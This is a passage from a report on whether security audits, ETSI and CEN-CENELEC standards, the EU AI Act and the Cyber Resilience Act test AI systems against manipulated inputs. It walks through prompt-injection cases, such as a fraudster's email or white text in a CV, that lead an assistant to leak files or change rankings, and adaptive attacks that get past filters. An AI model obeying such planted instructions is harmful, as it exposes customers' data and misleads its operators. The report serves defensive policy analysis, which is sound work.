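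### An auditor visits the insurer

Suppose a competent auditor examines the claims assistant before the fraudster's email arrives. The assistant can read the inbox, open customers' files and send email. The auditor checks ordinary controls, most of which appear in SP 800-53, and the insurer has prepared well.

| Control | What the auditor finds | What happens during the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
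| Access enforcement | The database rejects accounts without permission | The assistant has permission |
| Least privilege | The assistant has its own account, limited to three functions | The attack needs only those functions |
| Configuration control | Someone approved and recorded the model version and system prompt | The attacker changes neither |
| Vulnerability scanning | No outdated software | The attack uses no software flaw on the scanner's list |
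| Protection against malicious code | A scanner checks every attachment | The email has no attachment |
| Input validation | The system rejects malformed or oversized messages | The email is short and well formed |
| Encryption of stored data | Customers' files are encrypted | The database decrypts the file for the assistant |
| Event logging | The log records every file opened and every email sent | The log records the theft as normal work |
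| Penetration test | Testers failed to break into the network or the customer website | The attacker doesn't break into either |
| Incident response | The insurer has a plan and rehearses it every year | Nobody starts the plan, because nobody has noticed |

The injection can still work when every control passes. The auditor is right to pass them, because each control does what it is supposed to do. Even an audit after the theft might miss it. If the auditor samples 25 file accesses from the log and one of them is the theft, it will appear as an authorised account opening a file during office hours while a claims handler was using the assistant.

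A stricter auditor could object to the second row because the assistant doesn't need access to every customer's file. The NIST outline supports this reading, as it applies least privilege to models and agents and suggests restricting service accounts to specific datasets. The ordinary catalogue's least-privilege control could therefore help, depending on how narrowly the auditor interprets "least".

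The auditor could also ask the penetration testers to send rigged emails. If they wrote 20 and none worked, the report would probably read "no findings". But even if the attempts were independent, the success rate for emails of that kind could still be as high as about 14%, by the same calculation as for the 300 failed attacks earlier.

### What these certificates are good for

The case for conventional certificates is that an attack on a model does most of its damage through ordinary systems, and these are what auditors know how to check. The attack on Cline is good evidence for this, because it also depended on a shared cache, an unanswered warning and a credential that should have been deleted. Separating systems, answering reports of flaws and revoking credentials are all standard audit topics. Cline would have been much safer if it had handled them well, even with an agent that obeyed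 every bug report. (An audit might not have caught the last mistake, though, because someone did delete a credential, just not the right one.)

ENISA similarly says that general standards for information security and quality management are readily available for AI, but other standards need adapting. Berghoff and colleagues call defences inside the AI system a last line of defence and want other measures to reinforce them. At a border gate with automatic face recognition, for instance, a guard watching several gates may notice a mask that fools the camera.

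Logging and response help even when prevention fails. If another customer complains that a stranger has their policy details, the insurer can search the log for every time the assistant opened that file, find the outside address it was sent to, and check which other files went there. That same afternoon, it can stop the assistant from sending email. An insurer without logs would have to assume that all its customers were affected.

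But these measures also need to change for AI. A NIST report on a workshop with more than 400 participants warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants worried that an agent could fail faster than people can react. They also stressed that responders need access to useful evidence, which another company may hold, as it would have after a ShadowLeak attack.

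The insurer's log has a similar gap. It records that the assistant opened the file, but not that a sentence in an email prompted it to. To find the cause, investigators would need the full text the model received that morning, which an insurer might have deleted for privacy reasons. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine what AI systems should log, including where their data came from.

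## What do the new AI security standards require?

Standards bodies have begun to write security standards specifically for AI. These name attacks that older certificates leave auditors to decide whether to check for. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published one of them, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025 as European Standard EN 304 223. It covers AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. The other main text, the CEN-CENELEC draft mentioned earlier, is still unfinished.

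Scott Cadzow chairs the ETSI committee that wrote both the standard and its forerunner. His *Polish presidency AI workshop* traces the forerunner to a public consultation on a UK code of practice. The forerunner, released in April 2025, had 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones that ETSI (2025) called "trackable". The December version also has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A European Standard isn't automatically a harmonised one, though, and ETSI mentions no request from the European Commission in its foreword.

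In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can ignore every recommendation and still conform. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

### What counts as withstanding an attack

The provision most relevant to manipulated inputs, 5.1.2-2, requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with crafted inputs so that it makes errors or does something unintended. This definition covers stickers on a road sign and the fraudster's email to the insurer. But ETSI doesn't specify which attackers a system has to withstand, how many attempts they get or how often they may succeed.

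Suppose three assessors check the insurer's assistant against this provision. The first reads the design documents, finds a filter for suspicious emails and passes the assistant. The second runs a fixed collection of known attacks, none of which works, and also passes it. The third uses an adaptive attack, which usually works, and fails the assistant. Nasr and colleagues' fixed and adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini showed that the second and third results could easily come from the same model. All three could defend their verdicts from ETSI's wording.

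ETSI evidently uses "withstand" to mean something weaker than stopping every attack. Probably no assistant based on a language model could meet that stricter standard, since competitors in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena beat all 13 models they attacked. ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after developers and operators have applied controls. Under 5.1.3-1.3, operators choose controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two insurers with the same assistant could therefore both claim to conform, even if only one has a person approve every outgoing email.

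The publicity for the standard was less cautious. In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), Cadzow says the work lets organisations place "full confidence" in resilient AI systems with security built in from the start. He may have meant only that people can trust a system if it is resilient, but someone still has to determine which systems are resilient.

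### Documents, tests and judgement

Some of the provisions that affect inputs are much easier for an assessor to check than others. The table sorts the main ones into those an assessor can check by reading documents, those that need only a simple test, and those for which ETSI states no pass mark.

| How to check | Provision | What the company has to do | Force | What the assessor would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
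| Documents | 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage risks | Shall | Read the analysis |
| Documents | 5.1.3-2 | Warn others about threats that the developer can't resolve | Shall | Read the warnings |
| Documents | 5.2.5-1 | Test every released system as part of a security assessment | Shall | Look for a test report |
| Documents | 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Should | Check who did the testing |
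| Documents | 5.4.1-2 | Test again after a major update | Should | Compare the dates of updates and tests |
| Test | 5.1.2-6 | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs | Shall | Try to open a file it doesn't need |
| Test | 5.2.2-2 | Limit attacks through an interface for outside customers, for example by capping requests | Shall | Send too many requests |
| Test | 5.4.2-1 | Log what the system and its users do | Shall | Do something and look for it in the log |
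| No pass mark | 5.1.2-2 | Withstand adversarial attacks | Shall | Attack the system, then decide how much success is too much |
| No pass mark | 5.2.1-4.1 | Check and sanitise data and inputs | Shall | Send rigged inputs, then decide how many may get through |
| No pass mark | 5.2.5-4.1 | Evaluate outputs for unintended influence by users | Should | Try to gain influence, then decide what counts |

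A company can meet the first group of requirements with very weak evidence. ETSI doesn't prescribe the kind or number of tests, so a report on 20 rigged emails would satisfy 5.2.5-1, as would a report on 30,000. The threat analysis could leave out prompt injection, because ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction but in none of the 72 provisions. It recommends that the analysis cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, the last two of which reveal information about a model's training data. A competent analyst would add prompt injection, but an assessor who works through ETSI's list won't find it there.

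ETSI requires inputs to be sanitised, which it defines as cleaning and checking data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. Removing malicious content from free text, such as a rigged email, is still an unsolved problem. The insurer could strip out white lettering and block a few suspicious phrases, and an assessor could confirm that both checks run. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested would also count as checks, although adaptive attacks usually got past them on Gemini 2.5 Pro. ETSI also ties this requirement to the model's design and later revisions, so it is unclear whether the insurer has to check every email that arrives afterwards.

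Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes closest to recommending a test for prompt injection. Under it, developers should make sure that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". That describes direct injection, in which the attacker is the user. The fraudster who emails the insurer neither operates nor uses the assistant, so on a strict reading the recommendation doesn't cover his attack.

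### The more useful provisions

The provision on permissions, 5.1.2-6, does more against the fraudster than any provision on inputs. It requires the insurer to restrict the assistant's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, and to assess the risk of granting them. An assistant that summarises new claims needs only the files of today's claimants. An assessor can test the restriction by logging in with the assistant's account and requesting an unrelated customer's file.

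Which files the assistant needs depends largely on how the insurer describes its function. If the insurer wants it to "answer any question about any customer", every file is necessary and the fraudster can reach them all. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 helps a little by requiring developers to manage the risk from abilities the system doesn't need, such as image processing in a product that uses only text.

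The duty to pass on warnings is also valuable. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it has to tell the operator, and the operator has to tell the users. An honest supplier of an insurance claims assistant would have to write that it can't rule out prompt injection. The insurer could then ask what the assistant might do during a successful attack, and the claims handlers would know not to rely on a summary when a large payment depends on it. But such a warning is hard to reconcile with a statement that the assistant withstands adversarial attacks. An assessor who has both documents would have to ask the supplier how both can be true.

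ETSI requires a company to go through its threat analysis again when a setting is added or changed, but only recommends that it treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. Operators must tell users about a new model before introducing it, but they could meet every mandatory requirement on updates without anyone testing the new model with attacks. Developers who build on a model released by someone else must rerun evaluations on it, but ETSI doesn't specify which ones, and an accuracy test would arguably be enough.

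### The instructions for assessors

A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity with the standard. The December text already describes it as providing guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems, but WiredGov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. ETSI had therefore published its requirements before the instructions for checking them, and an assessor who started work then had to decide without those instructions what "withstand" meant.

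Even when TS 104 216 is complete, suppliers may not have to follow it, because ETSI lists it among the references that are "not required for conformance". A supplier could reject its methods and still claim to meet the standard, unless a customer or a certification scheme insisted on them. Whether they should insist will depend mainly on what TS 104 216 contains for 5.1.2-2. If assessors only have to confirm that the supplier considered adversarial attacks, two assessors will usually agree, but a buyer won't learn from their verdict how well the system resists attack. If assessors have to carry out adaptive attacks with a stated number of attempts, the buyer will learn much more, but each assessment will cost more and go out of date sooner.

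The same committee has written pass/fail criteria for a different problem, preventing people from using generative AI to make harmful deepfakes. Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk* describes the newer specification, TS 104 275, which builds on EN 304 223 and adds test scenarios with these criteria. The criteria are meant to help an organisation judge whether it has appropriate protections in place, which is easier than judging whether the protections would stop a determined attacker. Still, they show that ETSI can add testable detail when it narrows the subject to one kind of harm.

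Prompt injection is an obvious candidate for similar treatment. ETSI has also announced a report, TR 104 159, that applies the standard's principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive rules "where necessary". ETSI says the report will focus on deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality risks and copyright. Prompt injection isn't listed separately, though a leak like the one at the insurer might come under confidentiality.

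### The European draft for high-risk systems

The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, is more detailed. It is written for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, although companies can apply it to others. It mainly addresses providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name.

Following the draft in order, the provider describes the circumstances in which the system will operate, looks for vulnerabilities specific to AI, identifies the threats that could exploit them and works out which risks matter. The provider then chooses security measures, tests them and documents the results.

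CEN-CENELEC group the measures by type of attack, including one group for adversarial attacks and model evasion. Within each group, the measures serve to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. For a malware scanner, the provider might do the following:

- prevent some evasion by training the model on altered files;
- detect an attack by noticing a burst of nearly identical uploads;
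- respond by blocking the account that sent them;
- resolve the weakness by retraining the model;
- control the damage by running suspicious programs in a sandbox.

The last category, control, matters most for language models, because CEN-CENELEC define a control as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. A provider can therefore count the containment methods described earlier, such as requiring approval for outgoing emails, as well as attempts to make the model itself resistant.

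The draft covers prompt injection less clearly. CEN-CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection, but neither appears in the list of attacks in the draft's scope. Their definition of an adversarial example requires a small change to a typical input, which excludes an email that the fraudster wrote from scratch. Their definition of "model evasion" is broader and might include it. Another clause covers threats to generative AI, including language models. It appears to be short, though it could still be strict. It starts on page 35 and the next clause starts on page 36, whereas the clause on adversarial attacks runs from page 29 to page 31 and has a separate heading for each of the five kinds of measure.

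### How objective are the criteria?

CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. If the final standard includes them, it will go further than ETSI's. The headings of CEN-CENELEC's testing clause cover the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and events that trigger a new test. A provider who addressed all of these properly would have most of a threat model and much of what a reader needs to interpret the test results.

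The heading "Acceptance criteria" comes last and shares page 39 with four other headings. That leaves enough room for a rule on how providers set their own pass marks, but probably not for a table of maximum attack success rates for each kind of attack and use.

A criterion can be objective without measuring how well a system resists attack. For example, two assessors with the same records would agree on whether the provider tested the system against every attack on its list. They could still disagree on whether the attacks' remaining success rate is appropriate, at least until someone decides what counts as appropriate. CEN-CENELEC aim for an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity that takes account of the system's purpose, the setting and foreseeable misuse, and they write that the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

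If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", providers can also use another measure, provided that they justify it in the technical documentation. This exception is sensible because no one can produce a useful robustness certificate for a large language model. A rule that required one would exclude such models or tempt suppliers to present a meaningless proof. But the exception also means that the assessor may have to judge an argument rather than a test result. Suppose the supplier of the claims assistant writes that it can't reliably separate instructions from data and has trained its customers' staff to spot odd summaries instead. Assessors could disagree about whether that is adequate, and the fraudster's attack leaves a normal summary, so staff would have nothing odd to spot.

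CEN-CENELEC also exclude conventional cybersecurity, such as the security of the servers and networks around the AI system. Other standards already cover it, and repeating them would lengthen the draft without improving security. However, real attacks can exploit both the model and the web software around it, as EchoLeak did. If different assessors examine the model and the web software, each may pass their part and miss a flaw in how the two work together, as could happen with the three connected CaMeL agents.

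### Where the draft stood in late 2026

The CEN-CENELEC draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the August 2025 due date in its catalogue entry. The entry gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July. Comments can still change the draft, including its acceptance criteria. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €149.80, so a buyer has to pay to find out what a supplier's claim of conformity would mean. ETSI's standard is free to download.

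Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the citation in the Official Journal of EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. Companies will thus have an officially cited European standard for their procedures before they have one for their systems' resistance to attack.

### Guidance and taxonomies

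Two other documents often come up in discussions of AI security standards, but a supplier can't use either to show that its product resists attack. One is ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. CEN-CENELEC cite it as a draft international standard and adapt its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. Like ISO 26000, it contains no requirements, so it can't support a certificate.

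The other is NIST's AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. It describes attacks and possible defences but doesn't set requirements, so a claim to comply with it would be empty. Assessors can still use it as a checklist of attacks to ask about. ETSI lists it as a reference for threat analysis, although the December 2025 standard still cites the 2023 edition rather than the 2025 one.

Common definitions have some practical value. If a supplier reports that it tested for "evasion", the insurer needs to know whether the tests covered instructions in an email. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion as attacks with adversarial examples and treat prompt injection as a separate category, while CEN-CENELEC defines "model evasion" as any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. The same test report could therefore look complete under one definition but not the other.

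### What a buyer can order now

Certification companies are launching AI assurance services before the European standards are ready. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that the British Standards Institution announced on 14 October 2026, two of which could apply to a claims assistant.

In the first, BSI tests a finished application based on a language model, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. This is better than testing the model alone, because the insurer's fraudster attacks the whole application. The tests can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant or toxic, and how good the summaries are. The published list doesn't mention attacks, so an assistant could score well for summarising honest claims and still send a customer's file to anyone who asks for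 it in white text.

In the second, BSI assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 23894 standard. A company that passes gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. The certificate comes closer to certifying the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. But BSI still examines how the company handles risk, and a company can handle a risk in an orderly way by deciding to accept it. The insurer would learn more about manipulated inputs from the technical report than from the mark.

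### The case for requiring processes first

The drafters have good reasons for not setting pass marks yet. CEN-CENELEC point out that techniques for securing AI are still developing and are more mature for some types of system than others. Engineers can prove useful properties of a small network that reads aircraft sensors but not of an assistant that reads email, so a standard that covers both can hardly demand the same evidence for each.

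Any number the drafters chose would also become outdated. Suppose they had required in 2025 that fewer than 5% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed. GPT-5 Mini would have passed without any added defence, and suppliers would have had little reason to test further. The right number depends on the use. An insurer might tolerate a 2% attack success rate for an assistant that can only write summaries, but not for one that can make payments.

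Many companies would have to do something new even to meet requirements that an assessor checks only on paper. BSI found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal programme for governing AI, and that 28% knew what data their AI models used. BSI sells assessments, so it has an interest in such findings. But if they are roughly right, a company that lists its AI systems, limits their permissions and keeps logs is already ahead of most others. CEN-CENELEC have also reviewed existing methods of assessing AI conformity to identify gaps, so the drafters know this part of the work is unfinished.

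Immature methods are a reason not to set a pass mark, but ETSI could still have required developers to test with adaptive attacks, state what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had, and report the results. Each company could have decided what was good enough, and buyers could have compared two suppliers without an official threshold. The standard requires the insurer to run its own tests before using the assistant, with the developer's support. But it only recommends that developers share their findings with operators, so the insurer might never learn how often the developer's own testers broke the assistant's defences.

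## What does the law require, and when must conformity be shown again?

ETSI's standard is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Article 15(5) requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to resist attack. A provider that breaches this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

### Who has to resist what

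Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The provider has to ensure this. (Some papers, including Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, cite the duty as Article 15(4). In the official text, 15(4) deals with errors, faults and feedback loops.)

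Suppose a company uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and one applicant adds a line in white text to her CV telling the tool to put her first. She isn't authorised to change the ranking, only to submit a CV, so the duty, on its most natural reading, covers her attack. It is less clear whether the duty covers a recruiter who is allowed to use the tool and jailbreaks it, because the recruiter is hard to call a third party.

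The Act limits the duty in two ways. Security solutions have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which affects how strong they must be. Providers also have to include measures against particular attacks on AI, but only "where appropriate", so some systems may not need a given measure. For example, a tool that reads only dates and exam grades from fixed fields has little use for a prompt injection filter. The listed attacks are data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but not prompt injection. The Act describes the effect of an adversarial example as a "mistake" by the model, and a provider could argue that a model that follows a planted instruction hasn't made one. The general duty of resilience would still apply.

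Article 8 also lets providers take account of the state of the art, so they don't have to supply a proof that nobody can produce. Article 9 still requires the provider to judge that the residual risk is acceptable. If the model can't be made resistant enough, the provider can restrict what the system does or decide not to sell it for that purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that, for agents that use tools, the duty implies limits on privileges enforced outside the language model, which would make containment part of the legal requirement.

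Article 13 gives buyers a right to instructions for use that state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The provider must name the metrics for accuracy, but the Act doesn't expressly require metrics for cybersecurity. One provider might therefore report an attack success rate after 100 attempts, while another might only describe the level as "high".

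### Which systems the duty covers

The high-risk category leaves out most of the systems whose failures this report has described.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? |
| --- | --- |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Tool that sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Emotion recognition, where the Act permits it | Yes |
| Assistant that summarises home insurance claims | Probably not |
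| Malware scanner | Normally not |
| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity | Not as a biometric system |

The insurer's claims assistant is probably outside the Act's high-risk category because the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer can still require the same evidence by contract, but Article 15(5) doesn't oblige the supplier to produce it.

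The developer of the underlying model has separate duties. If the model is one of the most capable, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, the developer must carry out and document adversarial testing. But that testing is meant to find large-scale risks to society, and a developer could do it well without learning whether a rigged CV fools a particular recruitment tool.

### Routes to conformity

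Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, this is a self-assessment, so no outsider has to examine the system or test it by attacking it. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a **notified body**, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. The body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the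 assessment that the law already requires for that product.

A harmonised standard's presumption of conformity makes the assessment easier to pass but doesn't replace it. The quality management standard, cited in October 2026, gives no such presumption for resistance to attack.

A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can also create a presumption of conformity, once the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme. Under Article 42, the presumption applies only to the Article 15 requirements that the certificate covers. If a Common Criteria evaluation excludes a recruitment tool's model, the certificate therefore creates no presumption that the tool is secure against rigged CVs.

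### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

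The delay gives the standards bodies a little time to catch up. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN-CENELEC aimed to finish the overdue standards by the end of 2026 and allowed six drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote. The cybersecurity standard isn't due until January 2027. Even if it appears on time and the Commission cites it the same day, providers will have less than eleven months to apply it.

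Until then, a provider has to use its own threat model, tests and documentation to argue that its system meets the requirements of the Act itself. It can follow the CEN-CENELEC draft, but doing so creates no presumption of conformity, and the text may change.

The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing, and these do create a presumption of conformity. In *The risk of unreliable standards*, Casarosa (2024) criticised this fallback because the Commission would only have to consult an advisory body and would have no deadline for revising the specifications, although attacks change quickly. She also found the Act's cybersecurity requirements too vague, which still seems fair. Her complaint that Article 15 covers only the training of a model doesn't fit the adopted text, which also covers evasion, an attack on a model in use.

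Some national authorities have published guides. The one from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), isn't binding. It recommends that providers list the system's assets, identify the vulnerabilities of each, choose controls and review them periodically. It names evasion attacks and advises providers to design countermeasures before and during training. Until the harmonised standards are ready, AESIA refers companies to ISO/IEC 27001 and a related code of practice for cloud services, but neither requires testing with manipulated inputs.

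### An attempt at self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested what a provider can do without a harmonised standard. Their system was part of an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression. A camera captures the viewer's face, and a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. They assessed the system with a catalogue, similar to a detailed questionnaire, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

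The exercise improved the system. The original network's accuracy of 54% had looked tolerable, but tests showed that its average confidence was only 27%. A network that rated all four emotions equally likely would have a confidence of 25%. After Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the network and added training pictures, accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

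The study did not cover the catalogue's other four dimensions, including safety and security. It included tests on altered pictures, among them dark, noisy and blurred ones and some with simulated head coverings. Accuracy fell to 55% for blurred pictures but stayed above 66% for the other alterations. Nobody chose these alterations to fool the network, so the study gives no evidence about the duty in Article 15(5).

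It also shows how much freedom a self-assessor has. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 46%, below the 60% that Autischer and colleagues required overall. They accepted this because they had found no more training data and older people weren't the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art project, but a company under pressure to launch a product could make the same argument.

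Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that their result creates no presumption of conformity, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard. The Act also treats emotion recognition as a biometric use, so without harmonised standards or common specifications, a provider has to go to a notified body instead of assessing its own system.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a separate EU law on the security of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers many products that aren't high-risk AI, such as antivirus programs, smart speakers and coding agents that developers install on their own computers. It generally doesn't cover a service that runs entirely on the supplier's servers, unless a product depends on that service to work. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most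 of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

Some products fall under both laws. The law treats a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only if the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A manufacturer relying on the CRA must therefore still address manipulated inputs.

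The CRA's best-known rule is that manufacturers must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it counts as exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. A manufacturer can comply with this rule when the problem is an outdated software library by replacing the library before release. The rule is much harder to apply to a coding agent that will sooner or later obey an instruction hidden in a file. Read literally, the rule would keep every such agent off the market, because the weakness is known, attackers can use it, and nobody has a patch.

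Legislators probably didn't intend that, and the rule depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. One solution is to count only specific, documented flaws. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry in the public vulnerability databases, but the general tendency of language models to follow planted instructions doesn't have one. This makes the rule easy to check, but a manufacturer could ignore the weakness that made EchoLeak possible.

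It makes more sense to ask whether an attacker can exploit the weakness in the finished product, a reading that the CRA's wording permits but doesn't require. A successful injection may achieve very little if a coding agent runs in a sandbox without passwords or an internet connection, but the weakness is clearly exploitable if the same model has access to the developer's credentials and can publish software. The manufacturer can't repair the model, but it can change what the model can access.

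After the sale, manufacturers have to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in proportion to the risk. For prompt injection, that could mean switching off a tool or adding an approval step. They also have to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it, and provide more detail later. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. EchoLeak wouldn't have counted, because Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Covert data thefts may never be reported either, because the manufacturer has to notice them first.

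### Do the draft product standards test manipulated inputs?

ETSI is writing standards under the CRA for specific types of product. Two drafts from July 2026 cover products that attackers already target with manipulated inputs.

The first is EN 304 619, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026). It lists evasion attacks, such as malware that rewrites its own code, among the threats to antivirus products. But its technical requirements don't include a minimum detection rate or resistance to evasion. The draft covers detection only where it affects the security of the antivirus program itself, for instance because the scanner has to open dangerous files.

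Its test for known exploitable vulnerabilities is a search of public databases. The assessor lists the product's components, looks up each one and fails the product if any had a known exploitable vulnerability at release. Two assessors should reach the same verdict, which is an advantage. But they wouldn't catch an unpublished way to evade the scanner, and the test doesn't require them to look for one.

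ETSI pays more attention to the opposite error, blocking a harmless file. In corporate networks and other more demanding settings, the product must confirm a detection with several independent indicators before it acts, where technically feasible. ETSI sets no matching requirement for files that the scanner wrongly lets through. The drafters may have worried, sensibly, that a faulty detection could disable thousands of computers at once. Some requirements, such as regular updates to the detection rules, help indirectly against evasion.

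CERT/CC treated the Cylance case, in which adding the same text to almost any malicious file got it past the scanner, as a flaw in the product. An antivirus vendor could say that missing some malware is imperfect performance and not a vulnerability, since no scanner catches everything. That argument is plausible for an ordinary miss but less convincing for a bypass that works on almost any malicious file. The draft is now out for public enquiry and a vote. If the final version stays the same and the Official Journal cites it, a scanner that is easy to evade could still receive a presumption of conformity with the CRA's product requirements.

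The second draft, EN 304 631, is ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026). None of the headings in its technical requirements mentions prompt injection. Two call for the validation and sanitisation of external data, which could range from rejecting a malformed file to detecting an instruction in a calendar invitation. The headings on least privilege and on authentication for functions "whose use can cause harm" are more promising against prompt injection. If an assistant requires a PIN to unlock the front door, an instruction in a calendar invitation won't be enough to unlock it.

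### What reopens an assessment

Under the AI Act, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a **substantial modification**. This is either a change made after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or any change to the system's intended purpose. The CRA uses a similar test. The rules apply to the recruitment tool roughly as follows.

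| Event | New assessment? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider lets the tool reject applicants by itself | Probably | The change affects compliance and may alter the intended purpose |
| The provider replaces the underlying model | Depends | The original assessment may have allowed for it |
| The tool keeps learning within limits set in advance | No | The provider planned the change and documented it |
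| The provider blocks a newly found attack | Usually not | The change reduces the risk and leaves the purpose alone |
| Somebody publishes a new attack that works on the unchanged tool | No | Nobody has changed the tool |

The last row matters most for manipulated inputs. A tool can pass its assessment and fail the next day against a newly published sentence, without triggering a duty to assess it again. The provider must still monitor the tool in use and, if it has reason to consider the tool no longer in conformity, correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so the provider is the first to decide whether the new attack makes the tool's security inappropriate. A new assessment can still become necessary when a notified body's certificate expires, after at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products.

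Agents make it harder to say when a system has changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts during use, for instance as they accumulate memory, can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace the drift. An attacker could exploit that memory by planting text that the agent stores and follows weeks later.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical devices. A manufacturer can ask it to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to an AI device and how they will be tested. Changes within the plan don't need a new application. US law also requires makers of connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after the sale, and to fix "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle. The FDA has more discretion under the word "unacceptable" than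 European authorities have under "exploitable", because a weakness that nobody can patch may still be acceptable if the device limits its effects. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, names model evasion as a threat to AI devices, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

### The case for continuous conformity

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that a single assessment made when a product goes on sale can no longer describe the product's security. The paper is about AI agents that find and exploit flaws in other products, and it expressly leaves aside whether prompt injection fits the CRA. But its argument also starts from a new attack on an unchanged product.

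He identifies four assumptions behind the CRA: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a product's exploitable flaws can be known when it is sold, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that repairs can keep up. He thinks the law can still work if the first becomes less true, because manufacturers can document which flaws they fixed first and why, but not if the other three fail. An agent might find an old flaw in a certified camera next week for around $100 per attempt, and the certificate would remain valid.

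His best evidence is about how quickly attackers exploit flaws. In a collection of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with exploits, the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures show that a monthly update will often come too late for the flaws attackers choose. The collection leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, so it doesn't show that attackers exploit most flaws at once.

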